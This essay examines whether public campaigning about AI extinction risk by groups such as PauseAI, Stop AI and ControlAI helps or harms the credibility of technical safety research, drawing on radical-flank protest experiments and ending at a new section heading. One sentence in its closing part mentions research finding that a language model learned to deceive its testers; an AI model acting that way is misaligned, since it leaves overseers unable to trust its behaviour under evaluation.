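# Whether public advocacy about AI risk helps or harms the credibility of technical safety research

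## The dispute over public campaigning about AI risk

Technical safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. It includes alignment research, the attempt to give a system the goals its developers intend, and much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable models. Public advocates try to change what the general public thinks or does about the dangers of AI, through books, open letters, media appearances, protest or civil disobedience. Many of them worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

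Outsiders often mistake the researchers and the campaigners for one group. Both use the name "AI safety", they share some donors, and a few people belong to both. Joseph Miller, for example, leads the British branch of the protest group PauseAI and is also a safety researcher. Campaigners also cite researchers. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) describes protesters who gathered outside Downing Street that September after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. People in and around the field therefore argue about whether the campaigning makes the researchers more credible or makes their subject look like a cause for cranks.

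### Credibility with whom

Credibility is an audience's willingness to believe a speaker or a field, so it depends as much on the audience as on the speaker. Most of the public never read a technical paper and know the field, if at all, from news and video. Other scientists can read the papers, and their acceptance of the field, or its academic legitimacy, shows in publication, hiring, grants and stated opinion. Funders ask whether their money will do good and whether the recipient will embarrass them. Officials want advice they can defend to voters and colleagues, and they look at who paid for it. A march of a thousand people could convince a legislator that voters care about AI safety and also convince a professor that AI safety is mainly a political cause.

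A group's reputation does seem to vary by audience. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports a former Biden administration official's remark about how effective altruists (EAs) are seen. Their movement, which uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do good, supplied much of the early money and staff for safety research. The official said Silicon Valley sees them as one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator, while the left in Washington thinks "EAs are the devil". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that trust measured in one audience may not hold in another.

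### From *Superintelligence* to street protest

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought AI risk to a wide readership in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about machines far more capable than any human. According to Transformer, the book also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. People in the field had worried that publicity might start a race in just this way. For most of the following decade, they took jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and spoke to executives and officials far more than to the public, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (November 2025) calls the "inside game".

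In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about extinction from AI, wrote in TIME that under present conditions a too-powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a short statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google the same month and began to warn about the technology in public. AI researchers were divided over both the letter and the statement.

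These warnings reached a public that had barely begun to think about AI. Fortune (2026) notes that when Hinton quit, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres were not yet a political issue, so his warning had to persuade on its merits alone. Another insider's resignation, in February 2026, came just as opposition to data centres was becoming a political force, and it could draw on that anger. If Fortune's account is right, a change in public trust after a campaign is by itself weak evidence of the campaign's effect, because the technology and the politics around it were changing at the same time.

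In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and went on a media tour. That month activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people, and a London march in February 2026 drew about 300. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026 at around 1,000. Though growing, these crowds are still small for a political movement. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, a report on a 22-year-old's ten-day fast outside Anthropic's headquarters, Pho (2026) saw a gap between how urgent advocates say the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures.

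Politicians have moved faster than protesters. In September 2026, Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The same month, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a similar ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

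### PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 on a chat server. It is now a federation of more than fifteen national groups that wants a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually backed by a binding treaty. Its members march, write to their representatives and hold conferences, and its rules forbid them to break the law. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with a similar demand. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, the federation's chief executive, insist on that separation in their mid-2026 case for the federation, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A reader replied that the public will credit or blame each organisation for what the other does, and that only a change of name would prevent it. Researchers and campaigners who both call their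 work "AI safety" have a similar problem.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which practises civil disobedience, in 2024. According to PauseAI, they did so because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025) reports that police arrested Reichstadter and two other Stop AI members after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025. That month a member also jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference to abuse the speaker and the audience, so the group's hostility extends to the safety community. In August 2026, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), a 69-year-old activist was sentenced to 14 days in jail for obstructing OpenAI's entrance. The jury did not accept that fear of superhuman AI justified breaking the law.

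ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup, in 2023. It briefs politicians and reaches the public through media, but holds no demonstrations. Its stated aim is to prohibit the development of superintelligence (ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*), and its best-known success is a statement on extinction risk that British MPs and peers signed. It also pays popular video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 in total in 2025 and 2026.

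Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's political campaign, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most lay people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI. He thinks policy organisations act as if these people had heard of it and needed persuading, and so worry far too much about looking respectable. If he is right, researchers have less of a reputation to lose than they suppose, at least outside their own circles.

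### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, set out the opposing view in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared. He was alarmed less by the book alone than by signs of a coordinated effort around it. One sign was that MATS, a training programme that has launched many careers in safety research, had begun steering young people towards movement-building.

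He guesses that a mass movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and inequality, and on dislike of technology companies, because the arguments about losing control of AI are complicated and years of magazine coverage have not made them a popular cause.

Leicht argues that such a movement cannot change its demands as fast as good policy requires. Which rules would reduce the danger depends on shifting facts, such as how competitive Chinese models are, or how much computing power goes into training a model versus running it. Campaigners who had rallied people around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal threshold of 10^25 computing operations for a training run, would now hold an unworkable demand, and their followers would see any revision as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count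 the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht draws a comparison with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand and could not then unite them behind another. AI safety, he wrote, had no overarching goal of that size.

That last claim is now dated. A ban on superintelligence is an ambitious and simple demand, and by September 2026 lawmakers in two countries had taken it up. But the difficulty returns when someone has to define which systems the ban covers.

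He also worries that other causes will take over the movement. When leaders struggle to say what supporters should ask for, grievances that are easier to address come to dominate the coalition, and a politician who hears only that people want AI regulation can satisfy them with rules that do nothing for safety. Some later evidence fits this concern. A volunteer director of PauseAI's Australian branch, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. On 20 October 2026, a new group called Irreplaceable, whose founders include climate activists and labour union leaders, organised walkouts across 50 US cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that about two dozen people, some with signs about water and data centres, gathered outside OpenAI's office at a rally to demand a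 freeze on AI development. The causes are clearly mixing, but it is harder to say whether the others are pushing safety out, since the freeze was still the main demand.

Leicht's third argument is that donor-backed campaigning could discredit the public support that already exists. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped American states from passing their own AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht says the opposition worked because politicians believed it came from ordinary voters. In his view, 5,000 activists matter to politicians as a sign of a much broader public mood rather than for their own votes, and they would no longer be a credible sign if donors had recruited and placed them. Opponents could then dismiss all public concern about AI as astroturf, or fake grassroots support. In reply to a reader who thought the essay could be easily misunderstood,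 Leicht clarified that he objects to incubating popular engagement as a strategy but considers democratic engagement with the issue important.

Only the fourth step is about experts' own standing. Few people know the intellectual history of AI safety, so everyone else will judge the field by whatever is most visible, and a protest is more visible than a policy paper. Leicht cites the damage to the field from the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had given money to effective altruist causes, though his fall had little to do with AI. Opponents will blame safety advocates in general for each overzealous statement or misstep, and shared funders make the link easy to draw.

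Scholars of protest call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Leicht reads their research as showing that a radical flank can help moderates if the audience sees the two as clearly distinct. He thinks a movement incubated by safety donors will never look distinct from the organisations those donors also fund. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, was less sure whether a radical flank helps or harms. She told Transformer that it can raise attention for everyone or, particularly after violence, tarnish the whole movement.

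Leicht wants donors to distance themselves publicly from movement-building and credible organisations to stay out of it. He instead recommends narrowly focused groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse material, or groups of artists concerned with copyright. The public would not identify these groups as "AI safety", so their mistakes would do the experts little harm. He partly acknowledged a weakness in this approach in the spring of 2026, when he told Transformer that a huge gap in knowledge separates the small community of insiders from everyone else and that he had no solution to it.

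### PauseAI's case for one

Da Rui and Fournes open with an imagined meeting in which an expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament, who finds the argument convincing but does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and set her against an industry that her own government is courting, and no voter has ever written to her about the issue. They report a real counterpart from PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with their position and asked for more public support. In their account, experts have already supplied the argument, but it lacks a constituency, an organised body of voters whom a politician can see and count.

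The mechanism is partly about reputation. Fournes once worked in quantitative finance, where fund managers keep their clients after a loss only if everyone else lost money too. Politicians and senior professionals run the same risk when they voice an unusual worry alone. Once enough serious people share the worry openly, voicing it becomes the safe choice. On this view, clumsy letters from volunteers do no harm, because officials judge letters by how many arrive and how much commitment they show, and the briefers make the argument.

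The authors list five conditions for a pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major governments, a technical and legal framework, and the capacity to act when an event makes a pause politically possible. PauseAI offers to supply the public mandate, the political will and the capacity to act. It leaves elite agreement and the framework mostly to credible experts and policy organisations. So the campaigners' plan depends on the researchers' credibility, and at least some campaigners know it. The same Australian volunteers told a technical researcher in the comments that their meetings with politicians could not work without citing research like his.

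For the division of labour da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American strategist of social movements, who held that a durable movement needs four roles and stalls when one is missing or crowds out the others:

- **Citizens** treat concern about the problem as normal and legitimate. Experts such as Hinton belong here, and so do science communicators.
- **Reformers** work within institutions, drafting policy and briefing politicians. ControlAI and MIRI fill this role.
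- **Change agents** organise citizens into a lasting force. PauseAI claims this role for itself.
- **Rebels** force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. The authors assign the role to groups that build on general anti-AI feeling.

They call the scheme a practitioner's heuristic and not a law, which is fair, since they offer no test of it. They also concede more to Leicht than the scheme suggests. They write that if the public came to see PauseAI as a rebel group, it would lose its own credibility and make the citizen's role harder for everyone else. Their table of possible failures includes a reputation for hostility to technology, capture by other causes, and association with violence, which they call catastrophic unless the organisation acts fast. Both sides therefore believe that one group's conduct can damage another's credibility, but they differ on whether good organisation can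 prevent this. PauseAI relies on a charter, a code of conduct, a brand licence that the central organisation can revoke, and a public break with anyone who advocates violence. On shifting demands, it answers that a movement needs one clear demand. The authors regard the pause as an instrument and would give it up for a better one, though Leicht argued that followers do not give up demands so easily.

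The authors' most direct claim about credibility is that public worry about AI is rising anyway and, if nobody organises the public and offers a peaceful outlet, will turn hostile until caring about AI safety looks "socially radioactive". The Transformer article of April 2026 adds that silence has already done harm. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about the community's big mistakes, too much insularity was among the main complaints. One of them, the researcher Richard Ngo, said that outsiders can hardly know how far to trust a group whose stated motives lead to the same results as deliberately pursuing power.

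Da Rui and Fournes report a letter to the head of Google DeepMind signed by 60 policymakers, eight MEPs at the Brussels conference, and briefings for more than 40 members of the German parliament, all on under $600,000 since 2023. These figures come from an appeal for funds, and they measure activity without showing how legislators would have behaved otherwise. The British letter of September 2026 fits their theory only loosely. More than 70 parliamentarians were willing to act in public and the government still refused, which may mean that the constituency is too small, or that ministers would put the industry first regardless of the mail they received.

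### Speaking as a professional

*Your hot takes are killing your credibility*, an early 2026 essay by a ControlAI employee who used to do technical safety research, falls between these positions and gives advice on how to speak publicly. It divides public speakers into influencers, whom people follow for who they are and what they believe about everything, and professionals, whom people listen to for what they know. The author says a researcher who warns about AI is a professional and should describe the risk, answer questions about it, propose solutions, and keep quiet about all other politics.

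The author argues that a partisan remark loses listeners on the other side, changes few minds on the partisan question itself, and gives the AI industry something to quote against the speaker and then against anyone else who works on safety. The main example is a public conversation between Hinton and Bernie Sanders. While explaining how an AI might act through persuasion, Hinton alluded to the invasion of the US Capitol. Sanders, who probably shared the sentiment, paused and changed the subject. The author takes this to show that even a sympathetic politician wants a scientist to speak as a scientist.

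Some readers were not convinced. One wrote that neutral experts who keep to their subject have little influence at present, and that audiences guess a speaker's politics however careful the speaker is, so being open about one's views would do less harm than hiding them. Others pointed to climate science and vaccines, where professional messaging has a poor record. Another noted that the US defence secretary had just attacked effective altruism by name during a dispute with Anthropic, which suggests that opponents can make a field partisan without its members' help. The essay draws on experience in media work and contains no data. It is moderate only about style, since its author wants an international ban on superintelligent AI. One reply defending the essay held that nearly everyone in safety research should stop their research and warn the world instead.

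### What each side should expect to see

Nearly all of this argument is about policy. Leicht fears that campaigning will harm policy organisations and weaken the influence of public opinion in Washington. Da Rui and Fournes promise that it will bring votes and treaties. Neither essay addresses whether it will make universities more willing to hire alignment researchers, so readers have to infer the effect on research from what researchers share with campaigners: the label, some donors and some people. They could reasonably infer either harm or benefit. These links could expose researchers to guilt by association, but could also give them the safety in numbers that Fournes describes, which would reassure a head of department as well as a legislator.

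Leicht's argument implies an association effect on public trust, in which moderates lose standing because the audience does not distinguish them from the extreme group. If so, trust in safety researchers should drop after conspicuous protests, most of all among people who know least about the field. PauseAI's argument implies that trust holds or rises as concern about AI risk becomes ordinary. It is also compatible with a contrast effect, in which moderates look more reasonable beside someone more extreme. If the advice about professionals is sound, scientists should lose little trust by warning about AI but a lot by commenting on unrelated politics.

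The two sides disagree more directly about money. Leicht expects the link with campaigners to expose donors and their best projects to attack. Da Rui and Fournes hope to attract donors who would otherwise give nothing to AI safety, though they list crowding out as one way they could fail. If existing grants moved from research to campaigning, that would count against them even if total funding grew.

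Neither side says much about how campaigning affects recruitment to technical safety research. If it repels technically able people, applications to research programmes should fall or grow more slowly than AI as a whole. If it attracts them, applications should rise with publicity. Publicity might also draw people into the field and then lead them into advocacy, which application counts would not show.

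The inference is most indirect for academic legitimacy. If Leicht's fear applies to universities, other scientists would likely respond to loud campaigning with boundary-work, marking certain people or claims as outside science, and safety researchers would find it harder to publish and get hired. PauseAI can point to 152 professors who signed a statement from its German branch calling for red lines on AI, but signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than hiring a safety researcher. Scientists, unlike voters, can read the papers, so of the four audiences they have the least need to judge the field by its protesters. Campaigning may therefore make very little difference to them either way.

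## Experiments on how radical groups affect moderate ones

Leicht and the leaders of PauseAI disagree about how people react when a cautious expert and an angry protester speak for the same cause. Social scientists have long asked the same question about other movements, and several teams have recently run experiments on it. Participants typically read a short account of a radical protest and then rate a more moderate group with similar goals. None of these experiments concerns AI, and the moderate group always consists of campaigners. Applying the results to AI safety means treating protesters such as Stop AI as the radical group and safety researchers as the moderate one.

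### Contrast and association

Contrast works by changing what the audience counts as extreme. Someone who has just read about activists throwing stones at cars may find petitioners mild, even if they would otherwise have seemed a little zealous. Association, which psychologists call assimilation, happens when people put both groups in one category and their low opinion of the radical group lowers their opinion of the moderate one.

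Contrast and association predict different perceptions of moderates as well as different levels of support. Contrast should make moderates look less radical when a radical group is present, which should make it easier for people to identify with them. If association is stronger, moderates should look more radical and people should distance themselves. Both effects can occur at once, in different people or in the same person, and an average will then show only which was stronger.

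Experiments help because cause and effect are hard to separate in the history of real movements. A radical group may turn to sabotage because a moderate group is already getting all the attention, and it will then look as though the sabotage caused the moderates' success. This problem affects studies of Just Stop Oil's road protests and of donations to civil rights groups. Experiments avoid it by randomly assigning people to read about different protests.

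### Experiments in which moderates gained

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the best-known result in favour of contrast, from two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Everyone read about one invented activist group and then about a second, moderate one. The experimenters varied the first group's demands and tactics separately, and kept the description of the moderate group the same for everyone.

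An animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, drawn equally from Republicans, Democrats and independents, who read about two activist groups. The description of the first group varied between participants. It wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the use of animal products, and its tactics were either moderate or radical. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. The radical ones were blocking traffic, dousing streets and delivery trucks with animal blood and entrails, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. The second group was moderate and held demonstrations with singing and speeches. Support for this second group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among participants who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the rest.

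The climate experiment had 1,656 participants, and the team preregistered it, recording its hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. The radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderate group, called Global Warming Warning, taught the public about the scientific consensus, used research to develop good practice for particular places, lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully. Of all the moderate groups in these experiments, it most resembles an organisation of experts. The first group's radical tactics raised support for Global Warming Warning from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and people's willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions from 48.9 to 53.1.

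The effects were small. In both experiments, support for the moderates rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. The radicals also lost far more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by almost a point, about four times the moderates' gain.

Participants' perceptions fitted the contrast explanation. When the other group was violent, they rated the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, and those who identified with it more also supported it more. But Simpson and colleagues measured these perceptions without manipulating them, so some people may have identified with the group because they already supported it. In the climate data, contrast seems to have outweighed association without eliminating it. Part of the moderates' gain correlated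 with a belief that other people supported the moderates, and once the analysis accounted for that belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative.

Only radical tactics had this effect. Radical demands did not measurably change support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by what it does than by its mission statement. Most campaigning about AI, including PauseAI's, makes radical demands but uses lawful methods. If the result carries over to AI, a call to ban superintelligence would neither make safety researchers look moderate nor harm them.

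Stop AI breaks the law and has radical demands, and the animal rights data suggest that such a group may do less to increase support for moderates. Radical tactics raised the moderates' support by 0.42 points when the radicals had modest demands, but by only 0.05 when their demands were radical too. This is only weak evidence, because the difference fell just short of statistical significance and the climate experiment showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

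*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test, designed before Simpson's results appeared. The researchers gave people an invented newspaper article about a larger protest group and a smaller one. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third only the smaller group was violent. The text about the larger group was identical in the two versions where it was peaceful, so any difference in its ratings between them had to come from how the smaller group was described. The researchers measured support by asking whether people would join the larger group's protests, give it money or share its posts.

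In the British study, 485 people read about protests against a university's cuts to sustainable food at its events. The peaceful group held a demonstration and emailed staff and students. The violent group harassed people who ignored its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when the other group was violent, more than three times the gain that Simpson found. But judging by the published averages, readers seem to have rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme in that version, the reverse of what the contrast explanation predicts. Perhaps readers shifted their support towards whichever group they disliked less.

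In the American study, 455 people read an article about a campaign against fracking in Uintah County, where the movement had split over tactics. A peaceful group wore protest T-shirts to a speech by the mayor and hung banners outside fracking companies. A violent one rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the moderates was only 0.16 standard deviations higher when the other group was violent, which could be chance. Support for the radicals changed more, and was about half a standard deviation lower when the other group was peaceful than when it was also violent. People sympathetic to environmental causes supported the moderates more when the other group was violent, while unsympathetic people's support did not change, but the difference between these two sets of people was not statistically significant.

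The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. A gain of 0.16 is about the size of Simpson's. The American study had roughly 150 readers for each version, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. When Dasch and colleagues adjusted for how each participant rated the other group, they found a gain for moderates and a loss for radicals in both countries.

Participants in all four experiments read about two groups, and none read about the moderate group alone. The results suggest that researchers might look better beside a violent protest group than beside a law-abiding one, but they do not show whether researchers would look better or worse if nobody protested at all. This limits their use for the dispute about AI, because Leicht objects to building a movement in the first place, so his question is mostly about the comparison with no protest.

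### Experiments in which they did not

In the largest experiment, extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* (Fuller et al., 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, following a preregistered plan. Participants in the main conditions saw one of four climate protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control condition, the extreme actions reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger losses.

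This result deserves a lot of weight because the sample was nearly five times as large as Simpson's climate sample and was nationally representative, whereas the other teams had used online panels. An even split across the five conditions would put about 1,600 people in each, enough to detect a gain as small as the one Simpson reported.

*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) reports a German experiment in which disruptive protest did not change people's feelings towards Fridays for Future, the moderate youth climate group, or towards climate activists in general. In June 2023, 1,698 people read a realistic news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The report had three versions: the protesters stood in a park beside the ministry, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street and were attacked by drivers. Feelings towards both groups were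 the same in all three versions, although average support for the action itself was 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the protest in the park, 5.9 for the blockade, and 5.6 for the blockade where drivers attacked the protesters.

The German study used a convenience sample recruited through social media and an old email list. Participants were two-thirds male and further to the left than the population, although the results were much the same among older people, women, right-leaning voters and regular drivers. A more serious problem is that participants already had firm ideas about climate protesters. Among those who read about the protest in the park, 23% later said that the activists had blocked the street. Germany had been arguing for over a year about activists who glued themselves to roads, so one more news report could hardly change many opinions.

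### Disliking the activists and keeping the cause

In most of these experiments, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them. Germany was a partial exception, since readers approved less of the blockade but felt no worse about Last Generation, a group known for such blockades. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports that support fell in all six of its experiments, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. In five of the six, support for the movement's cause fell as well. Safety researchers are more likely to lose credibility if disapproval of a protest group spreads to everything connected with it.

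The evidence on climate is mixed. Jarren Nylund of the University of Queensland and colleagues compared a peaceful rally with a protest in which activists blockaded a building and spray-painted it, first among 178 Australian psychology students and then among 511 people in Britain. According to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), both samples judged the disruptive activists more immoral and supported them less. But the British participants, who answered more detailed questions, became more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it, and their support for the wider movement did not fall. The results were the same whether the target was a fossil fuel company or a shopping centre. In Germany, support for the protesters' demands was about the same whether or not they had blocked the street.

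In France, by contrast, support for climate policies fell. Research by Clara Vandeweerdt (described in University of Copenhagen, 2025) may explain part of the difference. People who saw coverage of disruptive protests ranked climate change as a more important issue, but some turned against the measure the activists wanted. After activists blocked a road to oppose new motorways in Denmark, people who saw the protest were more likely to favour the motorways. Support for a cause therefore includes at least two things, concern about the problem and support for a particular remedy, and these can move in opposite directions. A blockade at an AI company could leave people more worried about AI but less willing to back a pause. This pattern does not fit every result, since the German protesters' demands lost no support.

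Nylund gave Anthropocene magazine two possible explanations for his result. The public may distinguish activists from the cause more clearly for climate change than for some other movements, or so many people may already see the problem as urgent that disliking the protests doesn't reduce their support for the cause. The public has been discussing AI risk for a much shorter time. Someone who first encounters the subject through a blockade has little else to judge it by, so the reassuring results from climate research may be too optimistic for AI.

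### Why the results disagree

The table compares the experiments that measured what happened to a moderate group. The effect sizes are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Country | Most extreme action | Change for the moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | United States | Blood and entrails, advocacy of violence | Up 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | United States | Property damage, stones thrown at cars | Up 0.14 |
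| Dasch and colleagues, campus food | Britain | Harassment, an injured guard | Up 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | United States | Riot, vandalism | Up 0.16, could be chance |
| Fuller and colleagues | France | Damage to infrastructure | No gain found |
| Joly and colleagues | Germany | Road blockade | No change found |

Country may explain the different results, since moderates gained only in the English-speaking samples. But Britain, France and Germany each have only one experiment here, with its own design and cause, so the effect of country cannot be separated from those of the other differences. Political loyalties, which might be expected to explain differences between countries, mattered little within them. Republicans and Democrats in Simpson's study reacted to the radical group in the same way, and German voters of different parties mostly reacted alike too.

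The choice of tactic better explains the German result. The radical groups in Simpson's and Dasch's experiments used or threatened violence, while the Berlin protesters sat in a road. Perhaps a radical group has to shock people before another group looks mild by comparison. If so, Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's doors are too tame to help researchers. However, the French experiment included damage to infrastructure, which is close to what Simpson's climate activists did, and the moderates still gained nothing.

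How separate the two groups appear may also matter. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more when they openly disown the radicals, and to gain less, or lose, when opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one. They did not test either idea. The only relevant evidence comes from Dasch's two studies. The American moderates gained less than the British ones, and only the American article said that the groups had once been a single movement. Dasch and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the difference. But the American article also said that the groups had parted over tactics, which would make them look more distinct, and the studies also differed in cause, country and recruitment. Leicht's claim that safety organisations are too entangled with campaigners to benefit from the contrast is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

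The explanation that fits most of the results is that the effect depends on whether people are shown the moderate group. Simpson and Dasch described an attractive moderate group alongside the radical one, while the German participants read about a single protest and then rated Fridays for Future from memory. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that showing the two groups in quick succession encourages readers to contrast them, and that with a longer gap readers might be more likely to carry a bad impression from one group to the next.

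Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, note that people often read a single report about one protest, with no moderate group to compare it with. In their experiment, 1,907 people in Britain earned up to £2 in a counting task, read one such report on climate activists, and then decided whether to give some of the money to a climate charity. When the report was neutral in tone, radical tactics were indirectly linked to lower donations, through readers' judgements that the tactics were unacceptable and ineffective. This is weak evidence of harm, because the link was indirect and the analysis was exploratory.

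Coverage of AI protests often resembles the single report more than the paired descriptions. A story about a blockade at OpenAI may not describe what alignment researchers do, and when it does mention them, it may present them as the protesters' allies. Someone who read about the Downing Street protest, which followed an Anthropic researcher's warning, would have had little reason to see that researcher as the moderate alternative to the protesters.

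Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, note that laboratory studies tend to record a first reaction to an unfamiliar group, whereas real audiences see the same activists for months and may get used to them. They collected 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments on Fridays for Future and Last Generation. They used a language model, checked against human raters, to classify attitudes to Fridays for Future and expressions of anger. They then compared how attitudes to Fridays for Future changed after coverage of Last Generation and after coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

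In the comments at Die Zeit, a left-leaning newspaper, the odds of a more favourable view of Fridays for Future rose by 7% for every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days. At the right-leaning Die Welt, the odds fell by 5%. The tone of news articles towards Fridays for Future worsened as coverage of that group accumulated but held steady as coverage of Last Generation did, an unusual kind of contrast effect. None of these benefits lasted. Over the longer run, support among Die Zeit's commenters rose less after coverage of Last Generation than after coverage of Fridays for Future.

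People who comment on newspaper websites are unusually political, and other events could explain the results. Still, the findings suggest that contrast and association can both occur in one country, among readers with different sympathies. They also suggest that effects measured in an experiment within minutes of reading may fade.

### How many people must tell the groups apart

A simple calculation shows what is at stake when an audience contains both kinds of people. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from any study. Suppose that a share *p* of an audience can tell safety researchers from protesters and, after a conspicuous protest, trusts the researchers *c* points more because of the contrast. The rest cannot tell them apart and trust the researchers *a* points less. The average change in trust is then

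*pc* − (1 − *p*)*a*.

Setting the average change in trust to zero gives the break-even share of the audience that must tell the groups apart, *p* = *a*/(*a* + *c*), where *a* is the loss from association and *c* is the gain from contrast. If the gain and the loss are equally large, average trust in researchers rises once more than half the audience can tell the groups apart. If contrast adds 3 points and association subtracts 6, the break-even share is 6/9, or two thirds. In that case, average trust falls by 1.5 points if half the audience makes the distinction and rises by 1.2 points if four fifths do.

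The formula helps show where people disagree about AI. Leicht's argument implies that *p* is low. PauseAI tries to keep *a* small through its charter and by publicly breaking with people who advocate violence. Alfour points out that most people have never heard of extinction risk from AI, which adds a group whose trust does not change. These people bring the average effect closer to zero but do not change the break-even share among everyone else.

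The share will also differ between audiences. Computer scientists can easily tell a colleague from a protester, so *p* is probably high among them. But *c* may be close to zero, since people who can judge the work directly have little reason to think better of it because of someone else's protest.

At the break-even point, everyone has changed their mind but the average stays the same, so a flat average like the German one could result from a gain and a loss of equal size. Joly's comparisons by age, sex, party and car use showed no sign of this, but the German newspaper comments did split in that way. A survey that asks only whether trust in AI researchers rose or fell after a protest would miss such a split. It would also need to ask whether people saw the researchers and the protesters as one group.

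### Supporting a group and believing a field

The experiments measured support for campaign groups or their causes, not belief in a research field, and this is the main limit on all this evidence. Participants said whether they would join a protest, sign a petition, give money or share a post. Someone might refuse to do any of these things for Global Warming Warning and still accept every figure it publishes, or might give it money out of anger at oil companies without having any view on whether its science is sound.

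The proposed mechanism may not carry over to scientific credibility either. In Simpson's account, moderates gain support because people see them as reasonable and therefore as similar to themselves. Wanting to belong with a group is a better reason to march with it than to believe a claim that a language model has learned to deceive its testers, where the researcher's competence and honesty should matter more. A contrast effect could therefore increase support for moderates but do little for their credibility. The same doubt applies to the association effect, since a person can dislike a scientist's allies and still trust the scientist's measurements.

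Even research on protesting scientists mostly does not fill this gap. *Out of the labs and into the streets* experimentally compared a legal march with civil disobedience in climate protests and varied how far scientists were involved, which is closer to the situation of AI researchers than anything above. However, the paper states that it did not test whether the form of the protest affected the credibility of science. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were also ordinary members of the public, so the results give only indirect guidance on how a hiring committee, a grant-maker or a minister's adviser would react.

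## Donations, membership and campaign results when a movement has a radical wing

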